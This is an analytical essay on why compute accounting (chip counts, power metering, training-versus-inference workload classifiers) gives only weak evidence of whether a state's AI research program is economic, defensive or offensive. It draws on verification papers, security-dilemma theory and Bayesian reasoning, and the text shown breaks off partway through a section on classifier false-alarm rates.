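# Why compute accounting cannot reveal the purpose of an AI research program

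## What the inspector is asked to find out

An AI research program is an organized effort to build better AI systems. The largest programs run in data centers that hold thousands of specialized chips, and researchers have begun to work out how one government might check what another does there. This is called verification, in which one party makes claims about its activities and another tests them. Most proposals focus on checking amounts and compliance with rules, such as how many chips a state owns or whether a model went through a required safety test.

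Suppose a state has a data center used for AI research, and a rival state has negotiated access for an inspector. The inspector can count the chips and read the power meters, and may later be allowed to see more. The inspector's government wants to know what the research is for. The program's operator might be trying to sell better software, protect its own networks or break into someone else's. It is not obvious that chip counts and meter readings provide any evidence about which.

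### Compute and how to account for it

Compute means the processing capacity of AI chips, or the amount of calculation they have done. The unit for the amount is the FLOP, one floating-point operation, such as a single multiplication of two decimal numbers. For a set of identical chips the total is a plain product:

$$C = N \times p \times u \times t$$

Here $N$ is the number of chips, $p$ is each chip's peak operations per second, $u$ is the average fraction of that peak the chips reach, and $t$ is the time in seconds. In an invented but realistic case, 10,000 chips, each with a peak of $10^{15}$ operations per second, running at 40 percent of peak for 90 days, do about $3.1 \times 10^{25}$ FLOP.

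AI computation includes training, which changes a model's parameters (the numbers that determine how it turns input into output), and inference, which runs a finished model to produce output such as text or code. Automated AI research, the use of AI systems to do some or all of the work of developing AI, involves both. An AI agent proposes a change to a training method and writes the code for it (inference), starts a small trial run (training), then reads the result and tries again.

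*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) describes how an inspector could check a state's use of compute. It is a working paper from RAND, an American research institute, and had not gone through peer review. It covers only large-scale activity, meaning thousands of high-end chips running for several months. The scheme relies entirely on compute accounting, in which the inspector concludes that a state is following the rules because permitted activities explain all of its large-scale compute use. The inspector tracks compute rather than electricity or algorithms because electricity has too many other uses, and algorithms take up so little physical space that a state could easily hide them.

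The scheme breaks verification into four subgoals. The inspector has to establish that

- the operator really did the training or inference that it declared (subgoal 1.A);
- the declared models, data and code have the properties that the rules require (1.B);
- the known data centers did no other large-scale work besides what the operator declared (2.A);
- the state has no hidden data centers, or scattered collections of chips, large enough to matter (2.B).

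Compute accounting in its narrower, everyday sense is a way of reaching subgoal 2.A. Sensors outside the chips record power draw and similar readings, from which the inspector estimates how much calculation took place. The inspector then subtracts the declared jobs:

$$G = C_{\text{done}} - \sum_i C_i$$

If the chips in the example did $3.1 \times 10^{25}$ FLOP and the declared jobs add up to $2.9 \times 10^{25}$, the gap $G$ is about 6 percent. That might be an undeclared project or measurement error, since Baker and colleagues expect sensors of this kind to have sizeable margins of error. If the gap were large, the declared jobs would also seem to have run needlessly slowly, or the chips would have used more power than those jobs needed.

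Neither formula has a term for purpose. Each $C_i$ is the size of a job. An operator who declares a training run of $2 \times 10^{25}$ FLOP, and did exactly that run, passes the compute accounting whatever anyone later does with the trained model. If any of the four subgoals covers purpose, it is 1.B, in which the inspector examines the models, data and code themselves. Among the example rules that Baker and colleagues give, the closest to a rule on purpose is a limit on frontier models specialized for military use. They suggest writing it as a limit on data, such as data about weapons. They also concede that small-scale AI, which their scheme does not cover, may often be enough for a narrow military application.

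### Economic, defensive and offensive purposes

Purpose here means the use that a program's directors intend for its results. The purpose is economic if they want to sell a cheaper coding assistant. It is defensive if a ministry wants a model to find and repair flaws in the software of its own power grid, and offensive if a military cyber command wants a model to find and exploit flaws in a rival's grid.

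One program could have all three purposes. A model that reads code well is useful to the company, the ministry and the cyber command, and each of them could be paying for the same research. An inspector who asks for *the* purpose of such a program wrongly assumes that it has only one. The program may not even have a settled purpose, because its directors can disagree or put off the decision until they see what the model can do.

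A program's purpose is different from its model's capability, which is what the model can do. An inspector with access to the model can test its capability by running it. The test may show that the model finds flaws in grid software. That is useful to know, but it doesn't reveal the program's purpose, because the ministry and the cyber command would both want a model that can do this.

A program complies if it stays within the rules, which may have little to do with anyone's intentions. A program with an offensive purpose can comply with an agreement that only caps the number of chips, while a purely commercial program can violate it by concealing a cluster to protect its trade secrets. Baker and colleagues acknowledge that a technical rule, such as a ceiling on training FLOP, may not fully capture the policy goal behind it, and they leave the design of good rules to others.

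### Why a rival cares about purpose

States have long had a reason to ask about a program's purpose and not only its capability. *Cooperation under the Security Dilemma* (Jervis, 1978) describes how steps that make one state more secure tend to make others less secure, so that two states with no wish to fight can still frighten each other into an arms race. The severity of this dilemma depends on whether attack or defense has the advantage and whether a defensive posture looks different from an offensive one. Of the four possible combinations, the most dangerous is the one in which attack has the advantage and nobody can tell the postures apart.

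According to Jervis, when offensive and defensive postures look different, states that are content with things as they are can recognize each other. They get advance warning when another state starts to buy the tools of attack, so they can keep their own forces smaller in the meantime. They can also agree to ban weapons that are mainly useful for attack. But the reassurance is limited, because a state with a peaceful posture today may form aggressive intentions later.

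Delegates to the disarmament conferences between the world wars already disputed whether weapons can be divided into offensive and defensive. The Spanish statesman Salvador de Madariaga held that it depends on which end of the weapon one is looking at. The British foreign secretary, John Simon, replied that some weapons clearly fall on one side or the other even if the boundary is blurred. Jervis mostly sides with Simon and proposes that a purely defensive weapon is one that keeps an enemy out but cannot enter the enemy's land. Fortifications come closest to passing this test. Anti-aircraft missiles can support an attack even though they seem to pass. Egypt could not have attacked Israel in 1973 without the air defenses that covered the battlefield.

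A data center does well on this test because it is heavy, fixed to the ground, and cannot be used to invade. But *The GPT Dilemma* (Hickey, 2024), a paper on foundation models (large models that serve as the basis for many applications), points out that a model's parameters fit into relatively small files, which people can move without easy detection. A data center's immobility is therefore not reassuring in the way a fort's is.

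Hickey also doubts that the offense-defense question makes sense for something as early in the process as compute. Before a government can ask whether another state's capability is for attack or defense, it has to establish whether the capability is military at all, so the inspector has to take the two questions in that order. The order seems right for chips, which are several steps away from any weapon. But a civilian capability is not necessarily harmless, because, as Hickey notes, states can turn the economic gains from a general-purpose technology into military strength.

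### Distinguishability and integration

For the civilian-military question, Hickey builds on a framework from the political scientists Vaynman and Volpe, who describe dual-use technologies along two dimensions. Distinguishability is how easily an observer can tell military use from civilian use. Integration is how widely the armed forces and the civilian economy use the technology. An inspector has to see more when distinguishability is low. High integration makes whatever the inspector sees likely to reveal other secrets too, which sharpens the tradeoff between transparency and security that Coe and Vaynman described earlier.

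Vaynman and Volpe judge distinguishability by four attributes, and an AI research program does poorly on all of them.

The first attribute is physical properties. A battleship has armor and heavy guns that a cargo ship lacks, but a chip used for military research can be the same as one used for commercial research.

Another factor is the development pathway, meaning how far the military and civilian versions share steps of design and production. Military and civilian versions of foundation models share most of these steps, because developers first train a model on broad data and only afterwards fine-tune it, adjusting it for particular tasks with a smaller, specialized dataset.

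The third attribute, doctrine and deployment, covers where and how a state uses the technology. An inspector can observe little of this in a research program, because research comes before deployment.

The last attribute is speed of conversion, which determines how long other states have to notice a change from civilian to military use. Hickey expects converting a civilian model could be inexpensive, because fine-tuning costs far less than the original training. For example, a medical diagnosis model could become a tool for battlefield triage.

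To test the framework, Vaynman and Volpe classified 24 technologies that states have armed themselves with in the modern era. Some changed category over time, so the dataset has 29 cases.

| | Few uses | Many uses |
|---|---|---|
| **Military use easy to tell apart** | 2 cases: long-range rockets from 1970, satellites before 1970. States reached agreements with little difficulty over verification. | 16 cases, including warships, aircraft and artillery. Many agreements, with national intelligence or restricted inspections as the check. |
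| **Military use hard to tell apart** | 6 cases, including nuclear technology. Some agreements, at times with intrusive inspections. | 5 cases: cyber weapons, drones, motor vehicles, biotechnology from 1953, space technology from 1970. Almost no agreements. |

Vaynman and Volpe call the bottom right corner a "dead zone" for arms control. The one exception is the Biological Weapons Convention, which they consider flawed because of its verification problems. They expect AI to belong in the same corner.

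That expectation is a forecast by analogy, since AI is not among the 24 technologies in the data. AI chips would not have qualified either, because the selection rules exclude means of production and mere components of weapons, such as microprocessors. Five cases are also a small sample, and the classification rests on the judgment of the people who proposed the theory. Still, they explain the failures among those five cases by saying that states could not tell the uses apart and would not accept the inspections needed to do so, and both reasons apply fairly well to AI research.

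The rocket case is the most instructive for an inspector, because the same technology moved from one category to another. In 1964 the United States and the Soviet Union discussed a freeze on ballistic missiles. American intelligence could find the Soviet launch sites, but the Soviet space program used the same boosters and launch facilities as the missile force. The Americans asked for extensive on-site inspections, the Soviets refused, and the talks failed. By the early 1970s the missiles were in hardened underground silos, while space rockets had grown larger and still took off from well-known sites with a great deal of equipment around them. The Americans dropped their demand for inspections, and the two sides agreed on limits. Satellite surveillance had also improved, but Vaynman and Volpe attribute the change in distinguishability to the rockets themselves.

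If they are right, better instruments may not do for AI research what silos did for missiles. States would first have to build or use military AI differently from civilian AI in some way. Hickey sees a slight difference in hardware and rates the distinguishability of compute "low/medium", above data ("low") and algorithms ("very low"), because equipment in the field has to be durable and secure more than fast, and so tends to use older types of chip. But the inspector's data center is used for research, and Hickey grants that military research and development could run on off-the-shelf chips.

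### The order of the inspection

An inspector who wants to get as close to purpose as possible can start with measurements that reveal little and move toward ones that reveal a great deal. The operator's resistance will probably grow along the way. The work then runs in this order:

1. Decide beforehand what would make a measurement evidence of purpose, as opposed to evidence of size or activity.
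2. Count the hardware and infer what type of workload it runs.
3. Compare the quantity of compute with the amount that the operator's stated use would require.
4. Break the research compute down by activity.
5. Read the models, data, code and research logs.
6. Interview the staff, and look at who gives the orders and where the results go.
7. Write a finding that the evidence supports, and advise the negotiators on which rules would work without a finding on purpose.

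## How to judge whether a measurement is evidence of purpose

Suppose the power meters show that a data center ran close to full load for three months. This is only weak evidence of an offensive program. A military program in a hurry would work its chips that hard, but so would a company that sells a coding assistant, because AI chips are expensive and soon go out of date. An inspector who already suspects an offensive program may still take the reading as confirmation because it fits the suspicion.

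A measurement is evidence of a purpose only to the extent that it is more probable under that purpose than under another. Intelligence analysts call this property diagnosticity. *Psychology of Intelligence Analysis* (Heuer, 1999) describes a procedure for assessing it called Analysis of Competing Hypotheses. The analyst draws a matrix with the hypotheses across the top and the evidence down the side, looks for the items that best separate the hypotheses, and deletes any that don't separate them at all. The analyst would probably delete a reading of three months at full load, because it is about as likely under one purpose as under another.

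### The likelihood ratio

The likelihood ratio puts a number on diagnosticity. It is how many times more probable an observation is under one hypothesis than under another. To update a belief, the inspector multiplies the odds by this ratio:

$$\frac{\Pr(\text{offensive} \mid m)}{\Pr(\text{other} \mid m)} = \frac{\Pr(m \mid \text{offensive})}{\Pr(m \mid \text{other})} \times \frac{\Pr(\text{offensive})}{\Pr(\text{other})}$$

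Here $m$ is the reading, and "other" covers every program without an offensive purpose. The last fraction is the prior odds, meaning the odds before the inspector took the reading.

Suppose the inspector starts with a 20 percent probability that the program is offensive, or odds of 0.25, and then finds it running at full load. If 90 percent of offensive programs and 85 percent of other programs run at full load, the likelihood ratio is 0.90/0.85, or about 1.06. This raises the odds to about 0.265, a probability of 21 percent. The probability barely changes because full load is almost as common among other programs, which is easy to miss if the inspector looks only at the 90 percent.

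Suppose instead that 60 percent of offensive programs and 3 percent of other programs produce a reading. The reading is then 20 times as likely to come from any given offensive program as from any other program, so it raises the probability that a program is offensive from 20 percent to 83 percent, or odds of 5 to 1. This is far better evidence, although four in ten offensive programs would not produce it. If the reading is absent, the probability falls to 9 percent.

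These percentages are invented, and real ones would be hard to get. Nobody has a large collection of AI research programs with known purposes in which to count how often each reading occurs, and offensive programs would be the hardest to collect. So the inspector has to estimate both the ratio and the prior. Heuer's matrix doesn't use a prior, and the National Academies, which advise the US government on science, mention as a possible objection that the method gives no weight to how plausible each hypothesis was beforehand. The prior matters a lot in practice. If the inspector starts at 1 percent, a ratio of 20 raises the estimate only to 17 percent, so a reading that makes a distrusted state probably guilty can still leave a trusted one probably innocent.

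Many weak readings can add up to strong evidence if they are independent. A little over 50 independent readings, each with a likelihood ratio of 1.06, would be worth one reading with a ratio of 20. But readings from the same chips are not independent. Power draw, temperature and memory activity all depend on the same computing job, so an inspector who knows one of them can often predict the others. Reading the meter every hour instead of every day measures the load more precisely, but it doesn't multiply the evidence about purpose.

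Lumping all the non-offensive programs together can also mislead. Suppose the prior is 20 percent offensive, 10 percent defensive and 70 percent economic, and the inspector learns that the program's AI agents spend much of their time searching software for flaws. Suppose this is true of 90 percent of offensive programs, 90 percent of defensive ones and 10 percent of economic ones. The probability of an offensive purpose rises from 20 to 53 percent, but the probability of a defensive purpose also rises, from 10 to 26 percent, and the odds between the two are still 2 to 1. The inspector has good evidence that the program is about security, but still can't tell whether it is for attack or defense. Anyone who reports a likelihood ratio therefore has to name the two purposes it compares.

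### From purpose to measurement

A power meter has no direct contact with anyone's intentions. If purpose affects the reading, it does so in steps. The directors' purpose influences the content of the research, such as which problems the staff work on and which data they collect. The content influences the workload, meaning the mix, size and timing of the computing jobs. The workload then determines, with some noise, what the instruments record. With $P$ for purpose, $R$ for research content, $W$ for workload and $M$ for measurement, the chain is

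$$P \to R \to W \to M$$

Information theory has a result about chains of this kind, the data-processing inequality. Polyanskiy and Wu (2015), in *Strong data-processing inequalities for channels and Bayesian networks*, state it for three variables. For any chain $U \to X \to Y$,

$$I(U;Y) \le I(U;X)$$

The symbol $I$ stands for mutual information, which is the average amount by which learning one variable reduces uncertainty about another. The arrows mean that anyone who already knows $X$ would learn nothing more about $U$ from $Y$. Applied twice to the inspector's chain, the inequality becomes

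$$I(P;M) \le I(P;W) \le I(P;R)$$

A later link in the chain cannot carry more information about purpose than an earlier one. If the research content is a poor guide to purpose, the workload and the meter readings are at best equally poor guides. No analysis of the meter data can change this. A machine-learning system trained on the power readings, for example, only adds another link at the end of the chain.

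The usual unit of information is the bit, which is the uncertainty in a fair coin toss. An inspector with a prior of 20 percent has about 0.72 bits of uncertainty about whether the program is offensive. Using the earlier figures of 90 and 85 percent, learning whether the data center ran at full load reduces that uncertainty by less than 0.003 bits on average.

Mutual information is an average over readings, but there is also a limit on how much any single reading can reveal about purpose. The likelihood ratio of a reading is a weighted average of the ratios of the workloads that could have produced it, so it can't be larger than the ratio of the most revealing workload among them.

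Polyanskiy and Wu note that researchers often use the data-processing inequality to prove that something is impossible. Here, the inequality only sets an upper limit on how much a measurement can reveal about purpose. If offensive research had a workload that no other research shared, a good meter could detect it without violating the inequality. The argument against compute accounting therefore needs a further premise, that the workload or the content behind it differs little between purposes. This is a claim about AI research that no theorem can establish.

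### Ownership, siting and secrecy

The chain also assumes that purpose affects the reading only through the workload. This is often false in a real inspection, because the inspector will notice who owns the building, where it stands and how hard it was to get in, and all of these can correlate with purpose. If the armed forces own the chips in 40 percent of offensive programs and 5 percent of others, military ownership has a likelihood ratio of 8. Finding it would raise the inspector's probability that the program is offensive from 20 percent to 67 percent, without any meter reading.

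With $S$ for everything the inspector knows about the setting, the total evidence splits into two parts:

$$I(P;\, M, S) = I(P; S) + I(P; M \mid S)$$

The first part is the information from the setting alone. The second is what the measurement adds for an inspector who already knows the setting, and it can be larger than the information in the measurement by itself. For example, a heavy inference load at a company with millions of users is probably due to those users. The same load at a site with no outside network connection can't come from serving the public, so the inspector would look for another explanation. One possible explanation is automated AI research.

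A measurement can help an inspector judge a program's purpose if the inspector combines it with facts about the operator. Those facts come from ownership records, maps and visits, not from compute accounting. Baker and colleagues leave the ownership structures of AI companies mostly out of scope, although they think some of their mechanisms might help there too. Hickey expects that when a military uses off-the-shelf chips for research, inferring its intent would require a good deal of information about the user.

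The setting is also better evidence on some questions than on others. Military ownership helps to distinguish military programs from civilian ones, but it may barely change the odds that a program is offensive rather than defensive, because armed forces defend networks as well as attack them. Civilian ownership doesn't rule out an offensive purpose either, since a cyber command could rent chips from a commercial provider.

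Secrecy is even harder to interpret. Baker and colleagues note that an inspector could presume a violation when a state refuses to cooperate, as happens in nuclear nonproliferation. This is sensible for enforcing a rule, because otherwise any violator could escape by refusing, but refusal is weaker evidence of purpose. A company has trade secrets to protect, and a ministry that defends a power grid doesn't want a rival to learn which flaws it hasn't repaired. Both might refuse almost as often as an offensive program would.

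An operator's purpose can also affect a measurement without affecting the workload, if the operator tampers with the instruments. A broken seal on a meter is good evidence that the operator wanted to hide something, but it doesn't show what.

### Three ways in which purpose becomes invisible

When an inspector can't tell what a program is for, it helps to know where the information went missing, because the remedies are different.

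The measurement may discard the content. A power meter records watts. Two training runs of the same size on the same chips can draw much the same power even if one uses medical records and the other uses malicious code. Here better instruments do help. Polyanskiy and Wu give the size of the loss for the simplest noisy link, which passes on a yes-or-no answer and gets it wrong with probability $\delta$ in either direction. Such a link preserves at most a fraction $(1-2\delta)^2$ of the information. If a sensor misreports some feature of the workload 10 percent of the time, at most 64 percent of the information about purpose in that feature gets through. Cutting the error to 1 percent raises the limit to 96 percent. (How well real classifiers identify workloads is an empirical matter.)

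An inspector can do more than measure power. Baker and colleagues describe devices that intercept the data passing between chips, and security features inside the chips that could log what they do. These tools could give the inspector access to the code and data themselves. That would be content inspection, so the operator can be expected to resist it.

Better sensors cannot reveal purpose if a workload's content is the same for several purposes, because the information is missing before anything is measured. If a feature of the workload carries only 0.003 bits about purpose, a flawless sensor delivers only 0.003 bits. Corsi, Kilian and Mallah (2024), in *Considerations Influencing Offense-Defense Dynamics From Artificial Intelligence*, argue that whether an AI technology serves attack or defense depends on how people develop, deploy and control it, and is not an intrinsic property. Their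 example is pattern recognition, which can detect anomalies in a network or help an attacker avoid detection. They allow for some notable exceptions, and their argument leaves room for differences in development that an inspector might be able to see, so the overlap in content is a matter of degree.

Deploying a specialized weapon can be evidence of a state's purpose because the weapon is of little use for other purposes. Hickey discusses Aegis, an American missile defense system that can stop short- and medium-range missiles but would do badly against longer-range ones and be of little use in an attack. By deploying it, the United States could signal that it was worried about some states and not others. Hickey reports that Vladimir Putin supported its deployment in the Black Sea in 2009 because it would have done little against Russian missiles. A foundation model that predicts the paths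 of medium-range missiles might also learn to predict those of longer-range ones, which would make it harder for a state that deployed it to show that its aims were narrow.

The remaining possibility is that the purpose is undecided, or that it changes after the inspection. If the directors have not yet chosen, there is no purpose for an instrument to detect, and even a complete and honest interview would establish only that they haven't chosen. *Analysis of Competing Hypotheses* warns that people are poor at thinking of all the possibilities, and that an analyst who never considers the correct hypothesis will not arrive at it. An inspector who considers only economic, defensive and offensive programs will misclassify an undecided program as one of the three.

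A program's purpose can also change after an inspection establishes it. Suppose an inspector knows for certain that a program is commercial today, but 15 percent of such programs turn to offensive use within two years. The inspector can then be only 85 percent confident that the program will still be commercial in two years, and better sensors would not raise that figure. Fine-tuning could make such a change easy. Hickey mentions a similar problem in cyber operations, where a state may break into a network for defensive reasons and later use the same access to attack. Frequent inspections shorten the time a change can go unnoticed, but they don't help inspectors predict one.

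### How strong a claim the argument supports

Some measurements of compute are very likely to be evidence of purpose, because different purposes probably lead to somewhat different mixes of work, at least on average. For example, a program whose models also serve paying customers might have a load that rises and falls with the customers' working day. An inspector who saw that pattern would have some evidence of an economic purpose, even if the same models had other users. The claim that compute accounting "cannot reveal" purpose is therefore very unlikely to be true if it means that no measurement of compute ever changes the odds, since every likelihood ratio would then have to be exactly 1.

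A weaker claim is that measurements of compute shift the odds only a little, and shift them less when the operator wishes to mislead. The argument so far supports this claim, provided that purposes do overlap heavily in content and workload. The point about misleading operators follows from the likelihood ratio. Recall the reading that 60 percent of offensive programs and 3 percent of others produce. If offensive programs know that inspectors look for this reading, they will try to avoid producing it. Suppose only 5 percent of them still do. The ratio drops from 20 to 1.7, and finding the reading raises the probability that a program is offensive from 20 percent to 29 percent, instead of to 83 percent. Not finding it used to lower that probability to 9 percent, but now leaves it at about 20 percent.

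Baker and colleagues point out that a state trying to hide a violation would circumvent whichever check is least likely to catch it, so a verification system is about as strong as its weakest part. A program trying to hide its purpose would presumably alter the signs that are easiest to alter. In the example above, it might schedule some jobs to imitate a customer's working day.

If offensive research needed a different workload, disguising it would waste compute or slow the work, so some programs would not bother. For the same reason, a gesture that requires sacrifice can be more informative than a promise. Any state can promise to be peaceful, so the promise has a likelihood ratio close to 1. Some scholars of international relations think observers can learn about intentions from changes in military capability, especially from one-sided arms cuts, which an aggressive state would be reluctant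 to make. This is harder to apply to compute because chips have so many uses. A state that scrapped half its AI chips would give up commercial and defensive capacity along with offensive capacity. Its rivals could be sure it was able to do less, but they would have a much weaker basis for judging what it meant to do with the other half. The facts about compute that are hard to fake, such as the total amount, seem to be mostly facts about size.

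Scholars also disagree about whether states can discern each other's intentions. Rosato (2014), in *The Inscrutable Intentions of Great Powers*, argues that states cannot reliably judge them from each other's domestic characteristics or behavior. A Belfer Center policy brief on his argument explains that intentions are private information. Even in an open democracy, only a handful of people know the plans for using force against a major rival, and they can lie about them. Glaser, Kydd and colleagues (2015) responded to Rosato in *Correspondence*, published in the same journal.

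The case against compute accounting doesn't depend on whether Rosato is right. If he is, the inspector should also distrust evidence from outside the data center, including some of the evidence from ownership and secrecy. If he is wrong, and states can sometimes judge intentions from a rival's institutions or past conduct, the inspector can use that knowledge to set the prior, but it still wouldn't come from counting chips. Rosato's conclusion is also about reliability, so it is compatible with some evidence being better than none. A likelihood ratio of 1.7 is too weak to support an accusation, but it might justify asking the operator a question. Baker and colleagues suggest a similar approach to ambiguous signs of a violation, in which the inspector first requests clarification and moves on to focused investigations and more intrusive measures only if necessary.

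The weaker claim would be false if some measurement of compute had a large likelihood ratio between offensive programs and either defensive or economic ones, and the operator could not easily fake it. The most promising candidates are the type of workload and the difference between the compute an operator has and the compute its stated use would require.

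## Measuring the hardware and the type of workload

Counting the chips is the easiest part of the inspection. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) describes a low-tech method in which inspectors visit the data centers a state has declared, count the chips, and set up cameras to check that none leave. This needs no new technology, so it could begin as soon as the state let the inspectors in.

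A fictional reference cluster helps to show what the count is worth. It has 100,000 chips, each with a peak of $10^{15}$ FLOP per second, and they run at 40 percent of that peak for 100 days. The total is

$$C = 10^5 \times 10^{15} \times 0.4 \times (100 \times 86{,}400) \approx 3.5 \times 10^{26}\ \text{FLOP}$$

An American executive order in effect until January 2025 required developers to report training runs above $10^{26}$ FLOP (Rahman and Tajdari, *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry*, 2026).

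The operator could have used the whole total for one large training run, for about 3,500 experiments of $10^{23}$ FLOP each, or for inference. Models read and write text in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. *Beyond Repeated Sampling* (2026), a paper on how language models search for answers, gives the standard estimate of 2 FLOP per parameter for each token. A model that uses 100 billion parameters for each token (its active parameters) therefore needs $2 \times 10^{11}$ FLOP per token, and the cluster's total is enough for about $1.7 \times 10^{15}$ tokens. With that many tokens, two million AI agents could each produce 100 tokens a second continuously for the full 100 days.

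The last figure is probably too high, because chips often run at much lower utilization during inference than during training. At 5 percent utilization instead of 40, the same chips would produce about $2.2 \times 10^{14}$ tokens in the same time, and the total would be $4.3 \times 10^{25}$ FLOP.

The chip count is the same whether the chips are used for a large training run, experiments or agents. A company or a cyber command might want any of the three.

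### How far off the total can be

The inspector can establish the number of chips and the length of the period quite accurately, and can test a chip's peak speed against a known reference chip. Utilization is harder to determine, and Baker and colleagues estimate that it ranges from below 1 percent to around 90 percent, depending on the type of work, the hardware and how well the engineers have written the code. If the inspector knew nothing else about the reference cluster, its total could be anywhere from $8.6 \times 10^{24}$ to $7.8 \times 10^{26}$ FLOP.

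A power meter narrows this range. The inspector multiplies the power $P$ at each moment by the number of operations $e$ that the chips perform per joule of energy, and adds up the results:

$$C = \int P(t)\, e(t)\, dt$$

Suppose each chip and its share of the cooling together draw one kilowatt. The reference cluster then uses 240 gigawatt-hours in 100 days, and $e$ averages $4 \times 10^{11}$ FLOP per joule. If the inspector overestimates $e$ by 10 percent, the estimate of total compute will also be 10 percent too high.

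Estimating $e$ is hard because chips use power to move data to and from memory as well as to calculate, and some power leaks away. The energy an operation uses depends on its numerical precision, the chip's clock speed and the temperature. Training programs also often repeat a calculation because that is quicker than storing and fetching the result, so a chip may do more operations than the job requires. Baker and colleagues expect that an inspector might get only a "menu of options" from a chip's readings, such as one number of operations if the chip was training and another if it was running inference. The operator would then have to produce the results of one of them.

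They also describe a method that avoids this conversion. The inspector counts the hours chips were active and assumes the operator ran its declared jobs efficiently. The reference cluster has 240 million chip-hours. An honest operator who declares all $3.5 \times 10^{26}$ FLOP can account for all of those hours at 40 percent utilization. But if the inspector believes a competent operator would have reached 45 percent, the declared jobs should have taken only 213 million chip-hours. That leaves 27 million chip-hours unexplained, enough for another $4.3 \times 10^{25}$ FLOP at the higher rate. The inspector can't tell from the count whether the operator hid a project or wrote slow code.

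Accuracy also depends on where the meter is placed. A few standard electricity meters can cover a whole data center, but the inspector must subtract the power used by cooling, networking and ordinary processors, and each subtraction adds error. Metering every chip is more accurate but may mean altering thousands of servers. Rahman and Tajdari compared the two kinds of reading on a single desktop computer, using a smart plug at the wall and the graphics chip's own power sensor. For ordinary workloads, a straight-line fit that predicted the wall reading from the chip's reading was typically off by 38 watts. Averaging many readings reduces random errors like this, but not the error from a wrong assumption about efficiency.

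Baker and colleagues note that when Meta trained its Llama 3 model, the time of day alone changed the training speed by 1 to 2 percent. An error of 1 percent in the total would therefore be an excellent result, but 1 percent of the reference cluster's total is about $3.5 \times 10^{24}$ FLOP, enough for 35 of the experiments.

It is also thousands of times the cost of a fine-tuning run. Training takes about 6 FLOP per parameter per token, three times as much as inference, because the calculation that works out how to change the parameters costs about twice as much as running the model. Fine-tuning the 100-billion-parameter model on a billion tokens therefore takes

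$$6 \times 10^{11} \times 10^{9} = 6 \times 10^{20}\ \text{FLOP}$$

The 1 percent error is about 5,800 times larger than the compute used for the fine-tuning. At 40 percent utilization, the whole cluster could do the fine-tuning in 15 seconds, and 64 of its chips could do it in six and a half hours. The inspector would have to measure the total compute to within about two parts in a million to notice it.

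This is a problem for an inspector trying to determine purpose, because fine-tuning is the step most likely to differ between civilian and military versions of a model. An offensive program could need far more than one fine-tuning run, and a large enough undeclared project would leave a gap in the accounts, but an undeclared commercial project of the same size would leave the same gap.

### Telling training from inference

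A job that can't be distinguished in the total compute may still be detectable in readings from the chips that ran it. In workload classification, an inspector therefore infers the kind of computing from how those readings change over time.

Training runs in steps, each usually with three phases. In the forward pass, the model processes some data and makes predictions. In the backward pass, the chips calculate how each parameter contributed to the errors in those predictions. The optimizer update then changes the parameters. Inference needs only the forward pass.

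Gargiulo and Kulp (2026), in *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*, found that training is easiest to recognize by its optimizer update. Memory speed probably limits this phase more than calculation speed does, so the chip draws less current than in the other phases, and the current fluctuates at different frequencies. The phases differ most below 200 hertz.

Training one model on thousands of chips also produces a slower pattern. About once a second, the chips calculate at high power and then exchange results at lower power, so the building's power draw rises and falls with them. Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026), in *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power*, developed a method for following this rhythm even when it drifts. In their simulations, it caught at least 96 percent of training runs that the operator had not tried to hide, with a false-alarm rate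 of 1 percent, when the meter took at least two readings a second. They simulated the data because measurements from whole facilities are proprietary. They based their model of training power on published measurements, but they built the model of inference power themselves and have not checked it against real traces.

Two other studies used real chips. In one, Rahman and Tajdari recorded nine signals once a second from the monitoring counters built into NVIDIA's chips. The signals covered how busy the processor and memory were, how much memory was in use, power, temperature, two clock speeds, and the data flowing in and out. They recorded 1,404 runs on nine models of GPU, the usual type of AI chip, from a laptop part to current data center hardware. Of these, 867 were training, 352 were inference, and 185 were something else, such as cryptocurrency mining or physics simulation.

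The researchers cut the recordings into 30-second windows and calculated 166 statistics for each. They then fitted a random forest, a program that combines the votes of many decision trees, to classify whether each window recorded training. It was right 98.2 percent of the time on runs that were not used to fit it.

It could not have done this from average activity levels alone. In a separate test on one GPU model, 101 of 286 non-training workloads had a ratio of calculation to memory traffic within the range typical of training. Rahman and Tajdari conclude that a classifier has to use the pattern over time.

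Gargiulo and Kulp measured the current with a probe clamped around the power cables of a single NVIDIA H200. They took 930 five-second recordings covering 17 openly available language models and 25 kinds of non-AI work. Their classifier sorted the recordings into training, inference and non-AI work with 97 percent accuracy, even for models it had not seen. Always guessing "training" would have scored 55 percent. The inspector can also own the probe, whereas the operator's software could falsify the chip's own counters unless the hardware prevents it.

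These results are strong, and better than Scher and Thiergart expected in 2024, when they judged that a determined state could probably make it difficult to classify workloads from measures such as power. But the tests were small compared with the reference cluster. Rahman and Tajdari used single machines with at most eight GPUs, and they did not test a service that handles many users at once. Gargiulo and Kulp used one GPU and models of 4 to 21 billion parameters. Their inference recordings also cover only prefill, when a model reads a prompt, and not decoding, when it writes its answer token by token. A research agent that writes code does a great deal of decoding. Both studies also tested attempts to disguise training. Detection remained high against most of them but fell sharply against a few.

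Scher and Thiergart instead favor restricting what the chips can do. An agreement could require chips to be kept in groups of, say, 128, with fast connections inside each group and very slow ones to the outside. The slow connections could carry the text that goes in and out during inference, but not the much larger volume of data that chips exchange when they train a model together. The inspector could then be fairly sure, without classifying workloads, that the groups were not taking part in a large training run, but would not know what the text was about.

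### How often an alarm is right

The share of a classifier's alarms that are correct depends on how common training is, as well as on the classifier's accuracy. In Rahman and Tajdari's tests, the classifier was 98.2 percent accurate. It flagged 98.9 percent of the training windows and wrongly flagged 3.06 percent of the others, so an alarm was about 32 times as likely in a training window as in any other. Of all alarms, 97.4 percent were correct, but training made up more than half of the windows. Training would make up a much smaller share in a data center that mostly serves customers or runs agents, so at the same error rates, a smaller share of alarms would be correct.

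Suppose training accounts for 5 percent of the windows in the reference cluster. The probability that an alarm is right is then

$$\frac{0.989 \times 0.05}{0.989 \times 0.05 + 0.0306 \times 0.95} \approx 0.63$$

Out of 1,000 windows, 50 contain training, and the classifier flags about 49 of them. It also flags about 29 of the other 950, so more than a third of the alarms are false. With 100,000 chips and 2,880 windows per chip each day, the inspector would receive over 8 million false alarms daily.

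An inspector would not investigate each flagged time window individually. Training jobs last for hours, so the inspector could wait until the classifier flags several windows as training rather than raise an alarm over one. This helps less than it would if the errors were independent, because the classifier may mistake an unusual inference job for training in every window until the job ends.

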